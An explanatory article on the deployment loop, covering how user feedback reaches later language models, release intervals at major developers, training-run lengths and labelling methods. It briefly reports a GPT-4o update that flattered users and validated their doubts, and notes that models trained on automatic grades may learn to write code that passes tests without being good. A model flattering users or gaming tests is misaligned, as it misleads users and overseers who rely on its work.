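# Retraining time as a limit on how fast AI improves from deployment

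## How a deployed model's experience reaches the next model

A large language model writes text or code by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training improves the predictions by adjusting these numbers slightly, many times over, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. The adjusting normally stops when a company releases the model, so users work with fixed weights until the company releases a later version.

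Most language models therefore do not learn from use in any lasting way. Telling a model in a chat that it did a good job, for example, does not change its weights (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*). A correction does help within the conversation, because the model processes the whole exchange again before each reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, note that a model can often find and fix the fault in its own code once the user reports an error. But the weights stay the same, so the next user may meet the same fault. Some products also save notes about a user and add them to that user's later chats, but this changes only the text the model receives, not its weights.

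Companies have reasons to keep the weights fixed. Training on new material can overwrite older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fixed weights also make a product predictable. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart warns that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users.

What users teach a model can thus reach the weights only through a later version. The deployment loop is the cycle in which people use a released model and developers collect and label data from that use, train a model on it, then review and release that model. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects learning from deployment to be the next major advance. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted a satisfactory solution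 within 2026. If such learning becomes a main source of progress, the speed of that progress will depend on how long the loop takes.

### From a rejected edit to a new release

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a function that reads dates. The assistant proposes an edit that parses the month before the day. The programmer's files put the day first, so the programmer rejects the edit and types a short complaint explaining why.

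The loop begins when someone uses a released model and the exchange is recorded. The programmer's record contains the code the model received, the edit it proposed, the rejection and the complaint. The company usually has nothing else to learn from. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) stress in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* that training servers typically cannot reach the environments in which users run a model. Nobody at the company can open the programmer's files later to check which date order was right.

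The next step is data collection, in which the company determines which records it may keep. Since 24 April 2026, the terms of GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, have allowed it to train on records from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opt out. GitHub's list of these records includes outputs that users accept or modify, the code around the cursor, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It does not name rejected edits, though a broader entry for interactions with Copilot's features presumably covers them. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company does not train on code stored in a private repository, but it may train on prompts and snippets from a working session in that repository. The programme excludes business and enterprise plans, so if the programmer works under an employer's licence, the lesson about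 dates will not reach the next model this way.

Other companies draw a similar line between individuals and businesses. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on content from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless the user opts out, and by default it does not train on data from business customers. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), consumers can choose whether the company trains on their data, including coding sessions, and commercial customers are excluded. If consumers agree, Anthropic may keep their de-identified sessions in its training pipelines for up to five years. That storage limit gives little indication of how soon a session will be used, since one from today may enter training next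 month, in four years or never.

The records that remain after the collection stage are fewer and contain less personal information. It is hard to establish how many of them companies use. Dong and colleagues write that developers discard the experience that accumulates in deployment, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say much the same. OpenAI, however, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. Both accounts can be true if companies use a small share of a very large amount of data, but none of these sources gives a figure for it.

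In labelling, people or software turn each record into a judgment that training can use. The feedback delay is the time between a model's action and usable evidence of whether the action was good. The delay is short for an edit that a programmer reads at once. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues put it at no more than an hour for Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

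The simplest label is a number. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example in which Cursor's code-completion model scores 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected score of a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so a model that maximises this score will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual rule is more complicated because it also depends on the size of the suggestion.

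The complaint about the date edit contains information about days and months that the score of −0.25 lacks, but it is in ordinary language, with no label attached. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose showing the model the complaint and having it reassess its original answer word by word. Their method penalizes words that the complaint makes less probable and rewards words that it makes more probable. Alternatively, the company can pay someone to write the correct edit. Labelling therefore produces either a scored answer or a correct one to imitate.

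Training on these examples produces a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, which the company can release or train further. The long first stage, on very large amounts of data, produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it uses examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT used at the time, by taking a base model, training it on good example answers and then applying reinforcement learning.

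The rejected date edit can therefore enter the next round of post-training without waiting for a new base model, but by itself it will change almost nothing. Jackson and colleagues find the signal from users so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, so the model will probably learn to avoid month-first dates only if many users reject them in similar files.

The age of the examples also matters, because developers want on-policy data, which come from the same version of the model as the one in training. Jain explains that the usual method of estimating how to change the weights assumes actions from the current version, and the first change already creates a new version. After months in a pipeline, the date edit comes from an old model whose faults the newest one may no longer share. Data from a different model still have some value. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained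 Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 83.9 to 85.0.

Reviewers test a checkpoint, then decide whether to release it, train it further or drop it. OpenAI lists automated tests of skills such as coding, hands-on use by its own experts, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. Review time is the part of the period between the end of training and release that is spent on this work and the final approval. For the date edit, reviewers would want to check that the new version reads day-first files correctly and can still handle month-first ones. If no test contains a date, the new version may still misread day-first files and nobody will notice.

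In the rollout, the company moves users from the old checkpoint to the new one, which can be quick. OpenAI began rolling out one GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. When the update was found to flatter users and validate their doubts, OpenAI took around 24 hours to restore the earlier version. After the new coding assistant is rolled out, the programmer can ask for the same repair and get an edit that puts the day first. The company can then use the programmer's reaction to that edit in the next round of training.

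A few systems compress all these stages into cycles of hours or days by updating the deployed model's weights from live use. This is called online updating, and Cursor does it with Composer.

### Loop time, release interval and gain per loop

Loop time is the time from a user interaction to the release of a model that has learned from it. The release interval is the time between two successive releases. A company that prepares several versions in parallel can make the release interval much shorter than the loop time. Suppose that an imaginary company starts work on a new version every month and follows this schedule:

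| Use | Collection | Labelling | Training | Testing and review | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | February | March | April | May and June | 1 July |
| February | March | April | May | June and July | 1 August |
| March | April | May | June | July and August | 1 September |

The programmer who rejects the date edit at the start of January receives a new version on the first of each month from February to June. None of these versions reflects the rejection, because they are based on use between August and December of the previous year. The first version that reflects it comes out on 1 July, six months after the rejection, even though the company releases a model every month. The company always has six versions in progress, which is the loop time divided by the release interval. If it hired more teams and released twice a month, it would have twelve versions in progress, but the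 rejection would still take six months to influence a released model.

Each monthly version may well improve on the one before, because it adds another month of lessons. But the better data that an improved model produces takes about six months to shape a successor. Users' reactions to January's version shape July's, and reactions to July's version shape the following January's. A year of twelve releases therefore allows only two such steps in a row.

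Outsiders can work out the release interval from public announcements, but they usually can't see the loop time. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year from May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. It trained the April 2025 update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but does not say when users gave them, so the ratings may have been weeks or many months old.

Gain per loop is the factor by which a stated measure of capability improves in one pass through the deployment loop. If users accept 25% of an assistant's edits and one pass raises the share to 26%, the gain is 26/25, or 1.04.

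The measured improvement can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Jain reports that a new version of Cursor's completion model, the product of many passes, had a 28% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor and made 21% fewer suggestions. The acceptance rate improved by a factor of 1.28, but the number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of only about 1.01 (0.79 × 1.28), if both versions had the same number of occasions to suggest something. The factor can also be below one, which means the model got worse. The small group of users who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update before release seemed to like it, and the company released it partly for that reason. OpenAI later concluded that the ratings had probably made the model's flattery worse.

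### Improvement that does not come from deployment

A new version can be better than the last even if nothing from the last one's deployment went into it. Companies also train with more computing power, find better algorithms and buy data. OpenAI lists public web pages, material from partner companies and the work of human trainers as sources for its models, alongside what users provide. Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, and its predecessor, Composer 2, both start from the same open-source checkpoint of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model. Cursor credits the improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods, all of which it could have applied even if nobody had used Composer 2.

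An improvement counts as coming from deployment if the company could not have made it without people using the earlier version. Some cases are mixed. For example, engineers may read a hundred complaints about dates and then pay a supplier for new training exercises on date formats. The data came from a supplier, but the company learned from its users what to buy, so the improvement came at least partly from deployment. Outsiders will rarely be able to trace that connection.

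GitHub offers some evidence from a real product. It built its first Copilot models on public data and hand-crafted code samples, and later added other material. In March 2026 it announced that over the past year it had begun to include interaction data from Microsoft employees, and that this had raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. The announcement gives no figures, and its purpose was to persuade users to share their own data.

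Dong and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect, in a much simpler setting. They had small language models play two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, without telling them the rules. After each round, the model summarised what it had learned from its games, and the researchers trained the content of those summaries into its weights, using 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games per round. The improved model then played the next round. The share of games won rose from round to round, although the researchers kept the number of training steps per round fixed and used no human labels. By the third round, one model's responses had also shrunk to roughly 70% of their original length. The gain in each round came from experience alone, but players of these games see the result of every move immediately, and users of a coding assistant seldom provide such feedback.

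## How often models are released and how long training takes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, publishes a dated list of models that can be used to measure the intervals between releases. The list runs from February 2023 to 13 August 2026. Each model has a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one scale. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

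### Release intervals at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The time between releases depends on what qualifies as a release, so the table below uses two definitions, both based on Epoch's dates. The first includes every day on which a company released at least one model, including small and freely downloadable ones. The second includes only days on which a company released a model that scored higher than all of that company's earlier models. The figures are the median number of days between releases, with each interval assigned to the year in which it ended.

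| Company | Rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every release day | 51.5 | 41 | 32.5 |
| OpenAI | New company best | 85 | 61 | 49 |
| Anthropic | Every release day | 102.5 | 65 | 24 |
| Anthropic | New company best | 124 | 75 | 56 |
| Google | Every release day | 74 | 19 | 38.5 |
| Google | New company best | 133 | 67.5 | 134 |

OpenAI and Anthropic released models more and more often under both rules, but Google did not. In 2025 Google released a model about every 19 days, largely because it kept revising Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it beat its own best score only about every ten weeks. In 2026 both intervals roughly doubled.

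Each median is based on only two to twelve intervals between releases, and small decisions can change it a lot. For example, Epoch scores OpenAI's o3-pro 0.45 points above o3, and GPT-5 Pro 0.29 points above GPT-5, but the uncertainty around such scores spans several points. If neither model counts as a new best, OpenAI's median for 2025 rises from 61 days to 120. Epoch also appears to misdate the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 2024, but correcting this changes no figure in the table.

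The last column also leaves out intervals that had not ended by 13 August. By then OpenAI had gone 112 days without beating GPT-5.5 Pro, its best model in Epoch's table. Its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's most advanced model. If each Astra model beat OpenAI's previous best, the 2026 median interval rises from 49 days to 56.

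Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI released one more model between the two, upgrading its cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1 at its DevDay event a few weeks after the first Astra. With these three later release days included, OpenAI's median for 2026 under the first rule is 37 days, regardless of DevDay's exact date.

Anthropic began its Fable line with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and reached version 5.2 on 9 November, with one version in between. The two upgrades took 153 days, or about eleven weeks each on average. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, so counting product names would make Anthropic look twice as productive here as it was.

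The time between releases also depends on which date is counted. In Epoch AI's comparison of how long models have led its index, o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The interval between o1 and o3 is 3 days by the first date and 120 by the second. The gap between dates was smaller for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google announced it on 28 October 2026 and gave access to a selected group of security specialists (Mediafax, *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*), then opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The later date is more useful for the deployment loop, because ordinary users generate no data with a model until they have access to it.

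*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a separate count of 67 flagship releases from seven companies, also shows falling release intervals at OpenAI and Anthropic. It treats launches on the same day as one release. OpenAI's average interval between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in the first part of 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29. The list depends on Segreto's judgment of what counts as a flagship, and it has at least one gap. Segreto writes that Meta has released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch's table includes Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026.

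Segreto also doubts that the trend can simply continue. Part of the fall came from a one-time change, when companies stopped saving improvements for an occasional flagship model and began releasing them in small instalments.

Epoch's scores support this reading. Between September 2024 and August 2025, the highest score of any company's model rose by 13.4 points in five steps. Between August 2025 and June 2026, it rose by 12.5 points in seven steps. The rate was a little under 15 points a year in both periods, because new records came more often in the second but were smaller on average.

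Those records come from several competing companies, as does a popular figure for the pace of the industry. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A model loses that position whenever a rival releases something better, so the median doesn't measure one company's release interval or its loop time.

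### How long a base model trains

A training run, the period in which a developer's computers adjust one model's weights, takes months for a base model. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute (the total amount of calculation) when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate, the length of a run doubles about every two years.

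Epoch expects this growth to stop. Its central estimate is that runs longer than 8.6 months are not worthwhile, and that the trend will reach this limit around May 2027. If run lengths grow by a factor of 1.4 a year until then, a typical run in late 2026, half a year earlier, would last about 7.3 months (8.6 divided by the square root of 1.4). This figure is extrapolated from the trend, not measured from 2026 runs. The trend includes only models whose training time Epoch could estimate, so the figure will be inaccurate if more secretive companies train for much longer or shorter.

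### Why a longer run can produce a worse model

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why a company might want to train for less time. A company that starts later can use better chips and methods, and beyond a certain length of training this advantage outweighs the lost time.

Suppose that a company has a fixed sum to spend and wants the best possible model by a deadline *T*. It buys its chips on a starting date *S* and runs them until the deadline. The amount of calculation that a dollar buys per year grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so chips bought at *S* have a price-performance of

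*H*(*S*) = *H*₀ e^(*gS*).

The total calculation per dollar is this quality multiplied by the time the chips run:

*F* = *H*(*S*) × (*T* − *S*).

If the company waits another week, its chips improve by a proportion of *g* times one week. It also loses one week out of the *T* − *S* that remain. Waiting pays as long as the improvement is the larger of the two, and the two are equal when *g* = 1/(*T* − *S*). The best length for a run is therefore

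*L* = 1/*g*.

If chips improve at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run is about three and a half years. Better algorithms shorten it, because they give the company another reason to wait before starting. When Sevilla and colleagues added a rate of 0.541 a year for algorithms, based on a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, the best length fell to 1.2 years. It fell to 6.5 months when they also assumed that the company's budget would grow over time.

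Epoch's limit of 8.6 months comes from the version of the formula that includes both chips and algorithms, updated with newer estimates. Chip price-performance now grows 1.35-fold a year, which is a rate of 0.30 (the natural logarithm of 1.35). Algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a rate of 1.10. The sum is 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months. Epoch's interval for this limit runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, the formula gives about 12 months, and if they become six times as efficient, it gives less than 6.

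By the same formula, a training run that lasts a fraction *x* of the best length delivers *x* × e^(1 − *x*) times as much computation as a run of the best length, after adjusting for the quality of the algorithms.

| Length of run | Share of the best achievable result |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |

A company that stops training at six months loses almost nothing by this measure, and even a three-month run achieves two thirds of the maximum. Competitive pressure to release early could therefore keep runs well below the limit. But a developer that trained a new base model every month, with the same budget for each, would achieve less than a third of the maximum.

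In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which budgets keep growing and the company adds new chips during the run, but the training method stays as it was at the start. The best run length in this case is 10.2 months, but that figure still uses the 2022 growth rates. With Epoch's newer rates for chips and algorithms, and the old rate for investment, the same equation gives about 6.6 months.

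All of these figures assume smooth progress and a company that buys chips for one particular run, but real companies reuse their chips. Epoch AI found that, for five recent AI chip designs, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model known to have been trained on it was 3.9 years. Developers still using chips that old are probably not timing each run to catch the newest hardware. The formula also works poorly for a company that rents its chips, since it could wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a very large number for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues add that broken hardware and uncertainty make real runs shorter than calculated. About nine months is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on one run, and it is a poor guide to how long any particular company will train.

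### How releases come weeks apart when runs take months

If OpenAI had trained a new base model for each release in 2026, with runs of about 7.3 months and a release every 37 days, it would have needed six base runs in progress at all times, each using about a sixth of the available chips. Training one base model and making several releases from it takes much less compute.

Developers can build new versions of a model without repeating its base training. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and by May Cursor had built two versions of Composer on the same K2.5 checkpoint. OpenAI's process for updating GPT-4o also reuses an already trained base model.

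The evidence for other model families is only suggestive. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 4.0 × 10²⁴ calculations to train the May 2025 version of its R1 model and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2, released that December. The 5% difference could mean that V3.2 is an earlier DeepSeek model with some further training, or that the two models are the same size and were each trained from scratch. The estimates for GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, which the Chinese company Z.ai released twelve weeks apart, are identical, so they don't show whether GLM-4.7 was trained from scratch either.

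Runs can also overlap. While users work with versions of one base model, the company can already be training the next. Here is a schedule for an imaginary company that needs six months for a base model, one month for post-training and one month for review:

| Version | Base model's training | Post-training | Review | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | January to June | July | August | 1 September |
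| A2 | Same as A1 | September | October | 1 November |
| A3 | Same as A1 | November | December | 1 January |
| B1 | July to December | January | February | 1 March |

Users receive a new version every two months, although each base run takes six. Suppose the programmer with the day-first files rejects an edit from A1 on 1 September, and the company needs a few weeks to collect and label the record of that rejection. The record is ready too late for A2's post-training but is used in A3's, so it affects a released model on 1 January, for a loop time of four months.

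Suppose the company could teach this lesson only by including it in a base model's training data. Base model B has been in training since July, so the record would have to go into the data for base model C, which trains from January to June. The first version of C comes out on 1 September, a year after the rejected edit. The length of a base run limits the loop only for lessons that post-training cannot teach, while the shorter stages set the limit for all other lessons.

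The minimum length of those stages is harder to establish. Releases only weeks apart suggest that post-training takes weeks rather than many months, but they could also come from several teams working in parallel on longer projects.

### Starting again or continuing from a checkpoint

To make A2, the company can continue training A1 or go back to base model A and repeat the post-training with more data. For B1, it has to post-train the new base model from the start, because that model's weights don't include A1's post-training.

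Continuing to train an existing model saves the most time and computing power, because the company keeps the results of months of base training and most of what later training added, though new training may overwrite some of it. As Sevilla and colleagues describe, a developer can also stop a run, save the weights and the state of the optimizer (the program that decides how to adjust them), and resume on different hardware.

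The company cannot easily change the design it chose at the start. If algorithms really become three times as efficient each year, a base model with a nine-month-old recipe needed about 2.3 times as much computing power as an equally good one would need now. After two years the factor is nine. As the field improves, the company saves more by starting again, and at some point the savings outweigh the cost of another long training run. Starting again also lets it change the model's size and the mix of data from the beginning.

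OpenAI tried both approaches with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. The company trained it for ten months and changed its design along the way, carrying over the existing weights each time to avoid losing months of training. In 2019, it began training another system, Rerun, from scratch, using the design it had settled on by then. Widely used language models rarely reach a settled design, because developers keep changing the methods and the tasks.

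A restart also discards what earlier versions learned from users. Suppose A3 has learned to put the day first in files like the programmer's. B1 starts from a base model that was not trained on the complaint, so it may put the month first again. The company can prevent this by including the saved rejected edit, or a corrected example made from it, in B1's post-training. If the company deleted the records after training A3, only A3's weights still contain the lesson. The company could still have A3 write edits for many date-handling problems and train B1 to imitate the good ones, but someone has to know that dates need covering.

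Some lessons don't need to be carried over. A stronger base model may work out the date order from the surrounding files, which would make the old complaint obsolete. The lessons most at risk are those that no general improvement would supply, such as one programming team's conventions or the preferences of a particular group of users. If a company replaces its base model once a year and loses half of these lessons each time, part of each year's deployment is spent relearning them. A count of releases would not show this, since each new version could still be better overall.

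### From the newest training data to release

Many developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or no new information about the world. The time between the cutoff and the model's release is a rough measure of how long new material takes to reach users.

The software directory TrustList's page on GPT-6.2 Astra gives a training-data cutoff of 18 May 2026 and a release date of 17 November, a lag of six months. This is only one model, and the cutoff comes from the directory rather than from OpenAI. But the lag is plausible, since a company still has to finish training and review the model after it stops adding new material. Epoch notes in its study of chips that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement.

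Six months is the age of only the newest training material, which the cutoff marks. A model trained on decades of public text will have learned most of its facts from much older pages.

The lag for user data could be quite different. GPT-6 Astra reached its first users on 3 September, 108 days after the knowledge cutoff of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI applied the same cutoff to conversations and ratings, GPT-6.2 Astra learned only from the use of older models. If OpenAI used newer feedback in post-training, GPT-6.2 Astra may have learned from several weeks of GPT-6 Astra's use. A model can lack information about the summer's news and still have been trained on a complaint made in October, because a knowledge cutoff applies to information about the world, while users' ratings mostly shape behavior. Outsiders can't tell which case applies unless OpenAI publishes the dates of the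 user data it trained on.

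## The wait for data and labels

A company can record an edit as soon as a user sees it, but it can't learn much from the record until it has evidence of whether the edit was good. Suppose the programmer with the day-first files had accepted the month-first edit on 3 April, and the program reads one new file a day. That day's file is dated 03/04, which the program reads as 4 March without reporting an error. On 13 April it crashes, because there is no thirteenth month. The programmer accepted the edit within seconds, but the evidence against it took ten days to appear. If the wrong dates also went onto invoices, the full damage may become clear only when customers dispute them months later.

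### Feedback from seconds to months

| Feedback | Usual delay | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Seconds | Whether the user wants the text at that moment | Faults the user does not notice |
| A follow-up message | Minutes to an hour | What the user found wrong | Users who fix the fault themselves or simply leave |
| Survival of the code in a project | Days to months | Whether later work left the code in place | Why somebody changed it |
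| Result of a business or scientific decision | Months or longer | Whether the work achieved its purpose | Which of many actions and outside events caused the result |

A user's follow-up message can show which part of a response was at fault. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, and the model answers yes but adds a short sentence. The user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Their method aims to penalize only the added words.

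*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model learns more from the content of users' reactions than from their positive or negative tone alone. The content helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains from training on real conversations, but its experiments used a fixed collection of them. It proposes but does not test a model that keeps learning from its own users.

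Code survival takes much longer to measure. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines that people and AI agents added to 215 open-source projects, for at least five months after each project accepted them. With every contribution weighted equally, somebody changed or deleted 24% of the lines from supervised assistants such as GitHub Copilot, 35% of the lines from people and 38% of the lines from Devin, an autonomous agent. Among lines that changed, the median delay was 40 days, so a developer who checked after three weeks would miss more than half of the changes.

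A later change to a line is also weak evidence that the line was faulty. Of the later commits (saved sets of changes) that altered agents' code, about 36% fixed bugs and another 38% made improvements or added features. A fault may also be attributed to the wrong author. The researchers audited 325 contributions attributed to agents and found that an agent had written all the substantive changes in only two thirds of them.

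A developer could skip the wait if it could predict which code will survive. Rahman and colleagues tried this and found that a file's size and recent history predicted changes better than the agent's code did. Their predictions of when a change would come were only slightly better than chance. Survival seems to depend partly on how often a file changes, so a developer who rewarded a model for raw survival would partly reward it for working in files that rarely change.

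The results of business and scientific decisions take even longer to arrive. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the extreme case of a medicine against ageing, which might take 60 years to be shown to work. Even a result that arrives within months is hard to learn from. If a company's sales rise after an agent changes its prices, the cause may be the new prices, a competitor's mistake or the season.

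### Longer tasks and Patel's question

Longer agent tasks delay feedback, because they take longer to finish and users check on them less often. Jackson and colleagues expect that users of background agents may return only every few hours or less often. They also expect the feedback to become clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of one edit. The programmer may overlook a wrong date order in a single line but will probably notice it in a finished report. However, one judgment then covers hundreds of actions, and the developer must work out which of them caused the problem.

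Patel raised a related puzzle in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, an essay contest he announced in 2026. He asked why progress seemed as fast as before, or faster, when some people had expected it to slow as training moved to longer tasks. An agent that works for ten minutes before it receives a score gets 48 scores in eight hours, while an agent on an eight-hour task gets one, so each score on the longer task takes 48 times as much computing. Developers had also already made enormous increases in the computing they use for reinforcement learning, and could not quickly do so again.

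Sean Goedecke's blog post *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* offers three answers. First, developers may now waste far less computing on bugs in the training code, any one of which can ruin much of a run. Second, progress may have slowed without anyone noticing, since people find it hard to judge a system about as clever as they are. Third, a model's abilities also depend on traits such as persistence. Goedecke points to models that failed a long puzzle because they refused to work through hundreds of steps, although they could do any small part of it or write a program that solved it.

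The second answer is the easiest to check, because a hidden slowdown should show up in a measure that doesn't rely on impressions. The top score on Epoch's index rose about as fast after August 2025 as before. This check is imperfect because developers may train models specifically for the kinds of tasks in such tests.

Testing the other two answers requires experiments. A developer could train two copies of one model with the same code and amount of computing, one on ten-minute tasks and the other on eight-hour tasks, and then test both on new tasks of each length. If the second copy improved much less, long tasks would be an inefficient way to learn, and better code or more computing must have made up for that inefficiency elsewhere. To test whether the gain came from persistence, the developer could rerun the original model on the long tasks with software that stops it from giving up early.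 If its score rose nearly as much as training had raised it, most of the gain came from persistence. Goedecke provides no such measurements and doubts that even the laboratories know how much of their computing is wasted.

The older argument also leaves out a benefit of better models. A pass-or-fail score carries the most information when both results are equally likely. It carries one bit if the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. If other improvements raise a model's success rate on day-long tasks from 1% to 50%, each attempt becomes about 12 times as informative. *Why is AI still scaling?*, another response to Patel, attributes most of the progress to such improvements, especially better base models, data and product design.

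Fast progress on long training tasks does not mean that learning from deployment is fast. Coding models train mainly on simulated tasks, where software can score an attempt as soon as it ends and the developer can run many attempts at once. These methods do not shorten the wait for feedback from deployment, where a customer might take six weeks to discover a fault.

### Labelling by people

Developers can also pay people to judge a model's answers instead of waiting for users to react. Anthropic did this for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It recruited workers in the United States through the online marketplace MTurk and noticed that about 20 of them produced around 80% of the data. It then read samples of their conversations and kept the workers who wrote well. At each turn of a conversation, a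 worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one.

These light checks kept the process simple, but the labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

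*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, describes a similar process on a larger scale. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two replies from different versions of the model and rated how much better it was. Meta collected over a million of these comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. It used them to train reward models, which predict which replies people will prefer, and set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test these predictions.

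Anthropic updated its chat model and its reward model roughly every week for about five weeks and gave each new version to the workers. This phase produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. Meta received labels in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its model on them, though not necessarily one a week.

Neither cycle was a full deployment loop, because paid workers tested each version and the company did not have to release it to the public first. Both cycles indicate that labelling and post-training could fit into a week in 2022, once a company had recruited its workers. Meta also found that it could not collect all the labels in advance, because a reward model can quickly become inaccurate when the chat model starts to write differently. It therefore gathered fresh comparisons from the latest version before each new round of training.

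Labelling also gets harder as models improve. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 81% of pairs when they found one reply significantly better, but on 55% when they saw little or no difference. If most replies are good, a company will need more labels, or more expert labellers, to make the same progress.

### Building tasks with automatic scores

By 2025, developers were also buying reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build them, for example to teach AI models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that billions of dollars go to doctors and other experts for questions and example answers.

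*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that Mechanize, a company that makes environments, says each one takes an engineer about a week to build and targets one observed failure in a leading model. For the date problem, the engineer might create projects with different date formats and write tests that check every result. A hundred engineers could build a hundred environments in the same week, but each environment would still take a week to build.

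Hiring a hundred suitable people may also be impossible. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce experts. His own field, defending models against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, has a limited number of top specialists. He warned that a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop."

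An environment can be reused when the model changes, which is a large advantage over a batch of human comparisons. The new version can attempt the same tasks and receive new scores, so the data stay on-policy without more labelling. The company spends the week on an environment once per failure rather than once per loop, at least until the model solves the task every time and has nothing left to learn from it.

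Models can also do some of the labelling. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab had three language models classify programmers' reasons for changing code, and compared the results with 618 labels by people. The models scored 0.69 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other about as well, while simple keyword rules scored 0.38.

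Automatic graders shorten the labelling stage, but they can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet, and they may check the wrong thing. Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems. A model trained on such grades may learn to write code that passes the tests but that maintainers would not merge.

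### How many cases a comparison needs

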